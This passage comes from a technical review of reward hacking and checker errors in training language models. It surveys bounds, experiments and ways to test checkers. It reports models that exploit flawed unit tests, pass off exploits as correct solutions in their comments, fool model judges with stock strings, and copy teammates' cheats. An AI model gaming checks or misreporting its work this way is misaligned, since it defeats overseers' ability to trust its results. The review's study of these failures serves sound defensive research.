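- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − c·log d)

The first curve peaks at d = a/(2c) and returns to zero gain at twice that distance, where the divergence is four times as large. The second peaks at d = exp(a/c − 1) and returns to zero gain at e times that distance, where the divergence is about 7.4 times as large. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n form using data up to n = 1,000, then tested its predictions up to n = 60,000.

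Larger proxy reward models gave higher peaks in true reward. A larger policy gained less from optimisation but peaked at almost the same KL divergence from the initial policy. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same improvement, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare optimisation pressure between methods.

The KL penalty gave no measurable benefit beyond limiting how far the policy moved from its starting point. Runs with different penalties had the same gold score at the same divergence, so the penalty acted like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result could be sensitive to their training settings.

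*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that learn directly from preferences without a separate reward model, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. But a quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the data don't show that the logarithmic form is the better one.

### How much optimisation the data can support

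Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons made a proxy more robust, but they had no clean formula for the effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. In their model, the true rewards of possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A dataset compares M pairs of responses, and each response is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. Whatever the training method, the average gain in true reward is then at most

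σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the KL divergence from the base policy.

The two parts of the minimum come from separate limits. The first comes from a standard inequality, which bounds the gain by K/t + tσ²/2 for any positive t. Minimising this over t gives σ√(2K). The second comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. Even knowing which of these was best would allow a gain of only about σ√(2 log(2pM)), which is how far the best of 2pM normal draws typically exceeds the mean.

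If p is 1 per cent, the gain is at most 3.3σ with 10,000 comparisons and 4.5σ with a million, so a hundred times more data raises the maximum gain by 37 per cent. The useful divergence grows from about 5.3 to 9.9, and diverging further can't raise the maximum.

Aouad and colleagues also prove that a suitable choice of comparisons and proxy comes within a constant factor of this limit. The guaranteed gain then levels off instead of falling, so the decline in the earlier curves isn't inevitable. They tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. It explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation and fitted better than the alternatives they tried. The result doesn't apply to a fixed program that checks answers, because the program's errors don't shrink with more comparisons.

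### Heavy-tailed and light-tailed errors

The normal distribution matters in this model because it makes extreme values very rare. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows what can happen when extreme errors are more common. It defines the proxy as the true reward plus an error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of a value above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential in t.

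Suppose one answer in t³ has an error above t. One answer in a billion then has an error above 1,000. A policy that writes such answers 1 per cent of the time, and otherwise behaves like the base policy, gains at least 10 in average proxy reward. Its KL divergence from the base policy is only 0.15. With errors above a million, writing such answers once in 100,000 times gives the same gain at a divergence of 0.0003. The true reward hardly changes in either case, because nearly all the answers are the same as before.

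Kwa and colleagues prove this in general. If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed, then for any target proxy reward and any divergence above zero, some policy achieves that reward at that divergence. If the true reward is light-tailed, it can stay the same while the proxy reward grows without limit. No policy is optimal under a KL penalty, because Z, the average of exp(r/β), is infinite for every β. Training need not find one of these policies, since others with a high proxy reward may also have a higher true reward.

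Light-tailed errors are less dangerous if they are independent of the true reward. Suppose both are normal, with variance σ_V² for the true reward and σ_X² for the error. The optimal policy under a penalty of weight β then raises the average true reward by σ_V²/β and the average error by σ_X²/β. If the variances are equal, half of any gain in the proxy is a gain in true reward, however weak the penalty. Kwa and colleagues prove more generally that the average true reward grows without limit as β approaches zero, provided that the true reward has no upper bound and that it and the error are light-tailed and independent.

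The theorem's weak point is its assumption of independence, which Kwa and colleagues expect real reward models to violate. They say that the obvious ways of relaxing it make the theorem false. The same normal model predicts that the true reward never falls, which contradicts the curves that Gao and colleagues measured.

Kwa and colleagues examined the tails directly by sampling tens of thousands of texts and scoring them with two open reward models. Most of the score distributions looked light-tailed, and one was ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. A policy that used the highest-scoring sequence 1 per cent of the time would gain about 0.02 in reward at a divergence of 13.35, far less reward for the divergence than in the heavy-tailed example.

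The error of a pass/fail check has no tail, because it is 1 for a false accept, −1 for a false reject and 0 otherwise. Kwa and colleagues point out that a bounded reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart. But the theorem for light tails doesn't show that such a check is safe, because the true reward is bounded too and false accepts happen only on wrong answers. In the running example, no reward exceeds 1.2, but accuracy still approaches zero as β approaches zero, because the check accepts some wrong answers.

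Designers can accidentally create a heavy tail when they convert a residual into a reward. If the reward is 1/residual, it has no upper limit, and if residuals near zero are about as likely as slightly larger ones, the probability of a reward above t falls only as fast as 1/t. Using the negative residual as the reward avoids this because it can't exceed zero.

### Correlated proxies

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, derive a guarantee that doesn't require independence. It needs the correlation ρ between the proxy and the true reward on the base policy's outputs. Rescale both rewards so that each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy, and call them P and T. Then

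P = ρT + e,

where the remainder e has variance 1 − ρ² and is uncorrelated with T.

Let w(y) = π(y)/π₀(y) be the factor by which the new policy changes the probability of y. A policy's gain in any reward is the average of (w − 1) times that reward over the base policy's outputs. Applying this to each side of the equation gives

proxy gain = ρ × true gain + E₀[(w − 1)e].

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the last term is at most √E₀[(w − 1)²] × √(1 − ρ²). The average of (w − 1)² is the chi-squared divergence χ², another measure of distance from the base policy. Rearranging gives

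true gain ≥ [proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²)χ²)] / ρ.

If the proxy and true rewards have a correlation of 0.8 and the proxy reward rises by one standard deviation, the guaranteed true gain at a χ² divergence of 1 from the base policy is (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5 standard deviations. The guaranteed gain falls to zero at a divergence of about 2.8, and at 4 the bound allows a loss of 0.25 standard deviations. The guarantee also requires that the new policy never does anything the base policy couldn't do.

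Chi-squared divergence (χ²) penalises the exploit in the heavy-tailed example much more than KL divergence does. Raising an answer's probability from one in a billion to 1 per cent adds 0.15 to the KL divergence but about 100,000 to χ². This is because KL grows with the logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old, while χ² grows with the ratio itself.

In tasks with many steps, Laidlaw and colleagues apply the penalty to the policy's visit counts rather than its actions, because small changes in each action can add up to very different states. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step, because insulin costs money, pushed patients' glucose far outside the healthy range. For a language model that answers a single prompt, the two penalties are equivalent.

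The table shows the median true reward over five runs, with the best penalty weight for each method. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands:

| Training | Traffic control | Pandemic response | Glucose control | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| Proxy without a penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
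| Chi-squared penalty on visits | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 |

All four proxies correlated with the true reward under the base policy, but optimising them without a penalty led to much worse results. In traffic control, where the proxy was average speed, the trained cars blocked the slip roads so that motorway traffic could move freely. The chi-squared and KL penalties differed most in glucose control. For the language model, the advantage of chi-squared was smaller than the variation between KL runs. Choosing the best penalty weight required the true reward, which a designer usually doesn't have.

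### Training against the worst case

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, improve the bound by considering every true reward that has the given correlation with the proxy and finding the worst one for each policy. The derivation starts from T = ρP + e′, where e′ is uncorrelated with P. The part of w − 1 that is proportional to P can then do no harm, which leaves

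true gain ≥ ρ × proxy gain − √(1 − ρ²) × √(χ² − proxy gain²).

For a correlation of 0.8 and a proxy gain of 1, the two guarantees compare as follows:

| χ² | Laidlaw and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 1.5 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| 2.8 | 0 | 0 |

The new bound is much better than the earlier one for a policy that changes probabilities only according to the proxy, but both bounds reach zero at the same divergence.

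The 0/1 check in the running example has a correlation of 0.51 with the true reward. Two policies that always pass have the same proxy gain but differ in their distance from the base policy, measured by χ². The first keeps the base policy's ratio of right to wrong answers among those that pass, so its accuracy is 33 per cent and its χ² is 2.3. The second always gives a wrong answer that passes, and its χ² is 4. The newer bound guarantees a gain of 23 percentage points for the first policy and allows a loss of 10 for the second. These equal the actual changes from the base accuracy of 10 per cent. The older bound guarantees a gain of only 13 points for the first policy.

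Liu and colleagues trained policies to maximise the worst-case reward in the same kinds of environment. As expected from this objective, the policies had the best worst-case scores, and they remained competitive on the true reward. In a broader test on traffic control and pandemic response, the researchers drew 1,000 possible true rewards at each of several correlations. The robust policies had the highest average and the lowest variance over a wide range of correlations.

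Part of the improvement came from measuring the divergence more accurately. A neural network estimates w, and training it for longer also improved Laidlaw and colleagues' method. A variant that assumed the true reward was a weighted sum of known features did well when the assumption held, but did worse when the true reward included features outside the known set.

The method still needs a value for the correlation between the proxy and the true reward. Liu and colleagues tried several values and kept the one whose policy had the best worst-case score. The chosen value ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose. This procedure doesn't use the true reward, but it doesn't show that the chosen value is the actual correlation.

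### When to stop

Another approach is to stop training before the true reward can fall. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, 2023) treat each reward as a direction in the space of visit counts and assume that the designer knows an upper bound θ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. If training moves at an angle φ to the proxy's direction, its angle to the true reward can be as large as φ + θ. The true reward is guaranteed not to fall only while this sum is at most 90 degrees. They therefore stop training once the proxy gain per unit of distance moved drops below sin θ times its maximum possible value.

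In the running example with the 0/1 check, the angle between the two rewards is 60 degrees, so training may move at up to 30 degrees from the proxy's direction. The path towards the optimum with 33 per cent accuracy is at 11 degrees, which the rule permits. The direct path to always giving a wrong answer that passes is at 37 degrees, so the rule stops it.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the early-stopping rule in 30,400 combinations of simulated environments, rewards and settings. Without early stopping, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of them. The rule prevented all of these falls, but on average it lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward, depending on the environment. This is because it has to stop optimisation as soon as any true reward within the given angle of the proxy could start to fall, even if the actual true reward would have kept rising.

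The guarantee no longer holds if the designer sets θ too low. It still holds if θ is too high, but training stops too soon. The method also needs the visit counts, which are hard to estimate in large environments.

The angle is a problem for language models because it gives every possible output equal weight. If a check accepts 100 wrong texts for every right one, the angle is about 84 degrees and training would have to stop almost immediately, even if the base policy would almost never write any of the wrong texts. The correlation in the previous bounds weights outputs by how often the base policy produces them, so those texts would barely affect it.

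### Accurate reward models that lead to poor policies

A reward model learns from a sample of outputs, so its training error gives little weight to rare ones. Karwowski and colleagues note that a reward function can be accurate on its training distribution and still lead to bad behaviour, because optimisation changes the distribution. The resulting loss is the policy's regret, which is the difference between the best achievable true reward and the policy's true reward.

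Suppose a base model answers correctly 10 per cent of the time. A reward model gives 1 to every right answer and 0 to every wrong one, except for one wrong answer that it scores 2. The base model writes that answer once in 10,000 attempts. The reward model's mean squared error is 0.0004, and its correlation with the true reward is 0.998. Yet the policy with the highest proxy reward always writes that wrong answer, so its regret is as large as possible.

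A KL penalty prevents this only if it is strong enough for the error in question. The optimal policy is right 83 per cent of the time at β = 0.2 but only 4 per cent at β = 0.1, because at the lower value the extra point of reward outweighs the penalty for making such a rare mistake.

If the proxy's error is at most ε on every output, the policy that maximises the proxy has a regret of at most 2ε. Testing the proxy on the base policy's own outputs can't establish such a bound, because the test can miss rare errors. If an output that would ruin the optimised policy appears once in 10,000 samples, a test of 1,000 samples has a 90 per cent chance of missing it.

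## Random and systematic errors in a checker

Because a checker's error rate is an average, two checkers with the same rate can behave very differently. One might accept each wrong output with a probability of 15.8 per cent, while another might always accept a particular 15.8 per cent of wrong outputs and always reject the rest. Random errors mostly slow training down, but consistent errors can teach a model to give only the wrong outputs that pass.

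### Errors that ignore the output

Suppose a checker accepts any wrong output with probability p and rejects any correct one with probability q, whatever the output contains. Wrong outputs then have an expected reward of p, and correct ones 1 − q. With r* for the true reward, which is 0 or 1, one formula covers both:

E[r] = p + (1 − p − q) r*.

A policy's average reward is therefore p plus (1 − p − q) times its accuracy. If p + q is below 1, a more accurate policy always has a higher average reward, so the proxy ranks policies in the same order as the true reward. This is consistent with the theorem that a single error makes a check hackable, because that theorem is about checkers that always give the same verdict on the same output.

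Statisticians call the factor 1 − p − q Youden's index, J. It is 1 for a perfect checker, 0 for one that ignores correctness, and negative for one that accepts wrong outputs more often than correct ones. RLAWM's checker has error rates p = 0.158 and q = 0.049, which would give J = 0.79 if its errors were random.

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that in GRPO, a correct answer's average advantage exceeds a wrong one's by J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If half the answers are correct, RLAWM's error rates shrink this gap from 2.0 to 1.6. If only 5 per cent are correct, it shrinks from 4.6 to 2.0, because accepted wrong answers outnumber accepted correct ones by about three to one.

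In their simplified model of training, the share of wrong answers w changes at the rate

−η (J/σ) w²(1 − w)²,

where η is the learning rate. Every factor except J is positive, so the sign of J decides whether wrong answers die out or take over. For any positive J, noise affects only how long this takes.

Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems and randomly flipping the verdicts of the unit tests. They trained for 1,410 steps without a KL penalty and averaged five runs per setting. The untrained model solved 12.8 per cent of the validation problems, and the trained models did as follows:

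| False accepts (p) | False rejects (q) | J | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0 | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

As predicted, accuracy barely changed at J = 0 and collapsed when J was slightly negative. But the noisy runs were still less accurate than the clean run when training ended, so the experiment doesn't show that noise leaves the eventual accuracy unchanged.

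At J = 0.3, false accepts did more damage than false rejects. The formula J/σ suggests why. At the starting accuracy, the gap is 1.6 when all the errors are false rejects and 0.7 when they are all false accepts, because accepting 70 per cent of the many wrong answers makes the rewards vary much more. (Rad and colleagues instead cite a result about the late stages of training, but it predicts the opposite order.)

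With a KL penalty, random errors lower final accuracy instead of only slowing learning. They reduce the reward difference between correct and wrong answers from 1 to J, so the optimal policy with penalty weight β is the same as with a perfect checker and weight β/J. If a base model is right 10 per cent of the time and β = 0.5, the optimal policy has 45 per cent accuracy with a perfect checker and 35 per cent with RLAWM's error rates.

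Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, survey 58 studies and find that tolerance for random noise varies widely between models. In experiments by Lv and colleagues, reversing the rewards on 40 per cent of questions lowered Qwen2.5-7B's final score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, only from 75.9 to 72.0 per cent. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the rewards on 30 per cent of questions were reversed, although J was still 0.4.

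If a designer knows the rate p at which a checker accepts wrong answers and the rate q at which it rejects correct ones, they can replace the checker's reward r with (r − p)/(1 − p − q), whose average equals the true reward. This correction has to be applied after GRPO's normalisation, which would otherwise cancel it. Cai and colleagues also developed a version that needs only q, which they estimate during training by sending about a tenth of the rule checker's rejections to a small language model. Gupta and Joshi report that this version raised the final score from 20.4 to 31.2 with a checker that rejected correct answers because of their format. It failed in a study by Zhu and Kang, where the wrong reference answers came from the model's own mistakes.

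### Errors that depend on the output

Suppose instead that RLAWM's false accepts are systematic. The tests miss every instance of one type of error, which accounts for 15.8 per cent of the base model's wrong outputs, and catch all other errors. The measured false-accept rate is unchanged, but outputs with the undetected error always pass, while correct outputs pass 95.1 per cent of the time if the false rejects are still random. The policy with the highest proxy reward therefore always makes the undetected error. On its outputs, p is 1 and J is −0.049, so J can change during training even though the checker stays the same.

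A policy that is always correct remains optimal only if no wrong output is more likely to pass the checker than a correct one. Random errors meet this condition if p + q is below 1.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared the two kinds of error directly. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, for which an exact checker is easy to write, and added errors to that checker. The trained models' accuracy in one attempt was:

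| Error added to the checker | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects 50% of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers that contain a common formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
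| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Accepting half of all wrong answers at random lowered accuracy by 3 to 6 points, far less than any of the systematic false accepts did. The models learned to avoid systematic false rejects. When the checker rejected every correct answer in English, Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo added repetitive words that made the language detector misidentify the language. Their accuracy then improved, but later than usual.

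The 10 per cent tolerance matters most for physics, where numerical checks need some tolerance. By about step 50, the checker accepted nearly every wrong answer. Almost all groups then had equal rewards, and learning stalled. A checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the correct value gave worse results, especially for OLMo, although it accepted fewer wrong answers at the start. Another model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, could already get close to the right sum, and its accuracy eventually fell during training at every tested tolerance above 0.01 per cent.

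A careless addition still gives a total close to the right one, but a physics solution that uses the wrong formula will often be off by much more than 5 per cent. The 5 per cent rule may therefore do less harm in physics than these results suggest.

### Which errors training amplifies

The two trigger words had different effects because the models used them differently. The models opened with "Certainly" and then usually solved the sum properly, but to use "python" they wrote a program and made up its output.

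Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with a trigger's conditional advantage. They calculate the advantage that an exact checker would give each output, then average it over the outputs that contain the trigger. The value is positive if those outputs are correct more often than others. To see how it affects training, they made the checker accept any answer containing a chosen three-word phrase, with a separate run for each phrase. Four of the OLMo runs ended like this:

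| Phrase | Share of initial outputs | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

The last two phrases had almost the same conditional advantage, but the model dropped the rarer one and learned to add. With the more common one, it ended up repeating the instruction that contained the phrase and never answered. For a unit check, this suggests a missing factor of 2 is much more dangerous if the base model often makes that mistake.

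Whether models exploit an error also depends on how often it gets a wrong answer accepted. When the checker accepted wrong answers containing "python" only half the time, the models didn't exploit the error, since a correct answer was twice as likely to pass.

Real checkers can have systematic errors without being this easy to exploit. Zhang places the leaky unit tests from the programming experiment well inside the range where J is positive, and false accepts still hadn't increased after twice the original training time. But the average hides some damage, because close to half of the reward that the gaps let through went to programs with real bugs, mostly on tasks that an audit before training could identify.

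### Why random rewards can raise scores

A reward assigned by coin toss has p = q = 0.5, so J = 0 and the theory predicts no learning. Yet Shao and colleagues found that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. According to Gupta and Joshi, Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse, and most of the Qwen gain disappeared on a newer set of problems.

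Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to GRPO's limit on how far a token's probability can move in one round. They argue that this limit favours what the model already tends to do, and that Qwen's habit of reasoning in code happens to work well.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had seen the test problems before. Given the first 60 per cent of each problem, the model could reconstruct the rest for 54.6 per cent of MATH-500, compared with 3.8 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B. Formatting also inflated the gain, because the standard chat template lowered the untrained model's score and training mostly restored it to the level without the template. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found the same contamination in Qwen3-8B but no memorisation effect in Llama or OLMo.

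Contamination probably isn't the whole explanation. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) found gains in other model families and calculated that the limit's effect is too small to account for them. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an OLMo-2 checkpoint with random rewards on questions made of random tokens. When the tokens came with an instruction to solve a maths problem, accuracy on held-out problems rose from 20.5 to as much as 68.5 per cent within 500 steps. Neither the questions nor the rewards contained any mathematics, so training must have made an existing ability easier to use.

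A higher benchmark score therefore doesn't show that a reward carried useful information. This also applies to the physics results, because *Physics-R1* and RLAWM relied mainly on Qwen models. Comparing RLAWM's full reward with a judge-based reward on the same model gives better evidence than either reward's gain over the untrained model.

### Rule-based and model-based checkers

A rule-based checker compares the final answer with a reference by fixed rules, while a model-based checker asks a language model whether the two match. Rule-based checkers tend to err by rejecting correct answers, and model-based checkers by accepting wrong ones. Cai and colleagues measured both on MATH-500, and Gupta and Joshi report the results. The rule-based checker rejected 10.4 per cent of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, so its J was 0.90. The model-based checker rejected 16.2 per cent of correct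 answers and accepted 33.6 per cent of wrong ones, so its J was 0.50.

Rules miss more correct answers when those answers can take many forms. In one comparison, they accepted 86 to 93 per cent of correct answers in mathematics but only 35 to 58 per cent in general science. This is a good reason to use a model-based checker for physics. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) found that a strong model-based checker mattered most for training when answers were hard to verify.

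A checker's accuracy on a fixed set of answers doesn't guarantee that it will work well in training. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found that model-based checkers were more accurate than rules on such a set but easier to exploit. With one of them, the training reward diverged from true accuracy at around step 450. Checkers that output only a verdict were much more robust than those that wrote out a judgement. The paper recommends using rules alone where they work well and combining them with a model elsewhere. Applying the rules first and then the model added 2.3 points and increased training time by 25.7 per cent.

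Some model judges accept answers with almost no content. Zhao and colleagues replaced answers with a single symbol, such as a colon, or a stock opening, such as "Thought process:". On average, Llama-3-70B accepted these replacements 80.6 per cent of the time, Qwen2.5-72B 66.8 per cent and GPT-4o 14.6 per cent. When the researchers trained a model against a susceptible judge, 94 per cent of the trained model's outputs became "Thought Process:". Those judges date from 2024, so current ones may do better.

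In experiments by Li, Wu and Liu, 5 of 10 runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into empty outputs. Fine-tuning the judges on strings they had wrongly accepted prevented the collapses. A new search still found strings that the fine-tuned judges accepted 9 to 31 per cent of the time, so fine-tuning fixed the known errors but did not make the judges reliable.

### How exploitation depends on the learner

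An error in a checker has no effect on training until the learner produces an output that triggers it. In 2022 experiments with flawed proxies, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt varied the agents' capability. More capable agents often got more proxy reward but less true reward, and the change was sometimes abrupt past a certain level of capability.

A language model's existing habits also affect whether it exploits an error in the checker. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python" while training on the sums, so the error that ruined the two base models had no effect on it. Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models in an environment that let them overwrite the tests, and only two learned to do it. They also trained six models on example solutions before reinforcement learning, and 1.2 per cent of those solutions contained such a hack. Two of the six began hacking within 100 steps of reinforcement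 learning.

A stronger model can also make mistakes that are harder to detect. In a study cited by Gupta and Joshi, a language model that checked answers without a reference caught 68 per cent of wrong answers at first, but only 17 per cent when a stronger model wrote them. A checker's error rate measured with one model may therefore underestimate its error rate with that model's successor.

### From predicting the checker to exploiting it

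Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (PRIME), looked for signs of exploitation before it became frequent. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct on programming problems, using a test program with three deliberate gaps. A solution could exploit these by returning an object that compares equal to anything, ending the program early, or changing the test configuration. The reward was the share of tests passed.

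At regular points in training, Beigi and colleagues asked the model about a fixed set of solutions, and two other language models scored its replies. They defined a threshold for each ability, which the model crossed in this order:

| Training step | What the model could do |
|---|---|
| 27 | Judge whether a solution was correct |
| 47 | Predict whether the checker would accept it |
| 103 | Explain how to exploit a difference between the two |
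| 164 | Exploit the checker in at least 25% of its own solutions |

The pass rate on the flawed tests climbed to 86 per cent, while the rate on the complete tests peaked at 49 per cent near step 100 and then fell to 12 per cent. At step 40, the model described 82 per cent of its exploits as correct solutions in its comments. By step 200, it did so for only 14 per cent and acknowledged that 74 per cent were wrong.

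The replies also predicted later behaviour. Beigi and colleagues combined the three abilities into one score, the share of exploits for which the model showed all three. Some checkpoints had a high score although fewer than 5 per cent of their solutions were exploits. Twenty steps later, their exploit rate averaged 37 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for checkpoints that had low scores but had already been exploiting the tests 15 to 30 per cent of the time.

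Fixing the reward nearly eliminated the exploitation, but the model retained what it had learned about how to exploit the tests. At about step 180, Beigi and colleagues switched one copy of the model to the complete tests. Exploitation fell from 40 to 6 per cent within 20 steps and later to 3 per cent, while the score hardly changed. When they restored the flawed tests after 80 steps, frequent exploitation returned in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. In other copies, they closed two of the three gaps, and the model began exploiting the third.

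Suppressing the internal activity associated with the three abilities lowered exploitation by 26 percentage points but barely affected coding accuracy. This suggests that the knowledge helps cause the exploitation. However, all three gaps were deliberate and easy to describe, so subtler flaws in a check may not produce the same stages.

### Exploitation rates in deployed models

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan (2026) launched a public benchmark that measures how often AI agents exploit flawed tests or instructions. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that, across 25 scenarios, the rate was 0.8 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 4.1 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5. Gray Swan's announcement gives a range of 0.7 to 9.5 per cent for a slightly different list of leading OpenAI and Anthropic models. Fakti.bg's *Some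 AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports much higher rates for two other models, 50.9 per cent for Grok 4.7 and 62.8 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Even at the lowest rate, 0.8 per cent, an agent that meets 100 such opportunities has a 55 per cent chance of at least one exploit, assuming the risks are independent.

The rate of cheating also depends on what an agent has seen. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test, which only code that broke the rules could pass. Agents based on GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7 per cent of the time when working alone. In teams with a shared record of submissions, 94 per cent of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted then cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

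Part of this effect came from the approval. When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent. Of 68 agents who worked alone, 30 cheated after simply being told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. The record also showed agents a method that worked, which may be why many copied even rejected cheats. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who saw the rejected code still cheated. Vaid didn't train any of the models, so these changes came entirely from the text they were given.

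Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a cheat accepted. The test was equally faulty for every model, so a model's low exploitation rate doesn't show that the check is sound. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) looked for flaws in the checks themselves and found that frontier models could exploit 323 of 1,968 benchmark tasks, or 16 per cent, given only the task description. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 frontier models on a common set of tasks, and Gupta and Joshi report exploitation rates from 0 to 22.3 per cent.

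A rate of exploits that is low in deployment can grow in training. If 0.8 per cent of a model's outputs exploit a checker, about 12 per cent of groups of 16 outputs contain at least one exploit. On a problem that the model otherwise fails, a single exploit is the only output in the group that passes, and it gets an advantage of +3.87.

Benchmarks of cheating also leave out honest mistakes, such as a missing factor of 2 that a unit check accepts.

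## How to test a check before and during training

A designer can find many of a check's gaps before training starts. The easiest way is to read the checker's code and write down the property it tests in one sentence, without using the name of the check. For the dimensional term in *Physics-R1*, the sentence would be "the text mentions at least one unit, and the library recognises every unit it finds". An inconsistent equation can pass this test if the library recognises its units.

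### Reading the code

A tolerance setting can unexpectedly make a checker accept wrong answers. For example, a checker with a relative tolerance of one part in 10,000 accepts any answer that is off by one when the reference answer is above 10,000. That error hardly matters for a measured length, but it does for a count.

Other checkers never compare the output with anything outside it. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) examined 135 checkers for tasks in which an agent works across several applications, and 76 of them used only values the run itself had calculated. A run can pass such a checker if its numbers agree with each other, even if all are wrong.

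A written description also helps to find what the code leaves out. In AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated everyday apps, one task asks an agent to request money from each coworker who hasn't paid for a dinner. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026) points out that the tests match each new request to an expected payment but never count the requests, so an agent that sends a coworker the same request twice still passes.

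Some faults are easy to miss in the code because they depend on when the checker runs. WorkArena, a benchmark of office tasks in a web browser, sets a flag on the page if an agent changes a form field outside the task. The flag disappears when the agent submits the form, because submitting loads a new page. Reading the code also doesn't show which gaps a model will use.

### Making wrong outputs on purpose

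Mutation testing, a method from software engineering, measures which errors a check misses. The tester changes one thing in a correct output, confirms that the result is wrong, and runs the check on it. For physics, the changes should include errors that pass unit checks, such as a wrong numerical factor, a flipped sign or a swap of two quantities with the same dimension. For a check of an equation's residual, the wrong outputs should include trivial solutions, such as a function that is zero everywhere.

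Suppose the correct output is the projectile's range, v² sin(2θ)/g. If the launch angles are spread evenly between 10 and 80 degrees and the speeds lie between 5 and 50 m/s, two of the earlier checks have these false-accept rates:

| Mutation | Every equation homogeneous | Within 5% of the correct value |
|---|---|---|
| Double the result | 100% | 0% |
| Replace sin(2θ) with sin(θ) | 100% | 5% |
| Leave out sin(2θ) | 100% | 25% |
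| Replace v² with v | 0% | 0% |

The numerical check accepts a quarter of the formulas that omit the angle, because sin(2θ) is close to 1 for launches near 45 degrees. Averaged over the four mutations, it accepts about 7.5 per cent, but the rates for each class of error are more useful because the average would change if the tester tried more of one kind.

Testers also need to confirm that each mutation makes the answer wrong. For example, if an answer gives a projectile's range as 2v² sin(θ) cos(θ)/g, swapping the sine and cosine leaves its value unchanged. If the test labels the swapped version an error, it will record a false accept when the check was right to accept it.

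Abrich's results show that whether a test finds false accepts can depend on which errors the tester tries. AppWorld's tests rejected all 168 runs in which Abrich left out or altered some of the requested work. When Abrich repeated the last action instead, 39 of 48 runs passed. In 33 of these, the repeat added nothing to the stored data, but in the other 6 it created an unwanted duplicate. WorkArena's checker, called once after submission, passed all 36 runs that filled in an extra field. A tester who tried only omissions and wrong values would have found no false accepts in either benchmark.

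The results by class also help the designer choose a repair. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) wrote a careless arithmetic checker that accepted the first number in a response. It passed 100 of 120 wrong answers. Requiring a marked final answer reduced this to 28. Adding a test for contradictory answers caught none of those 28, but tightening the tolerance caught them all.

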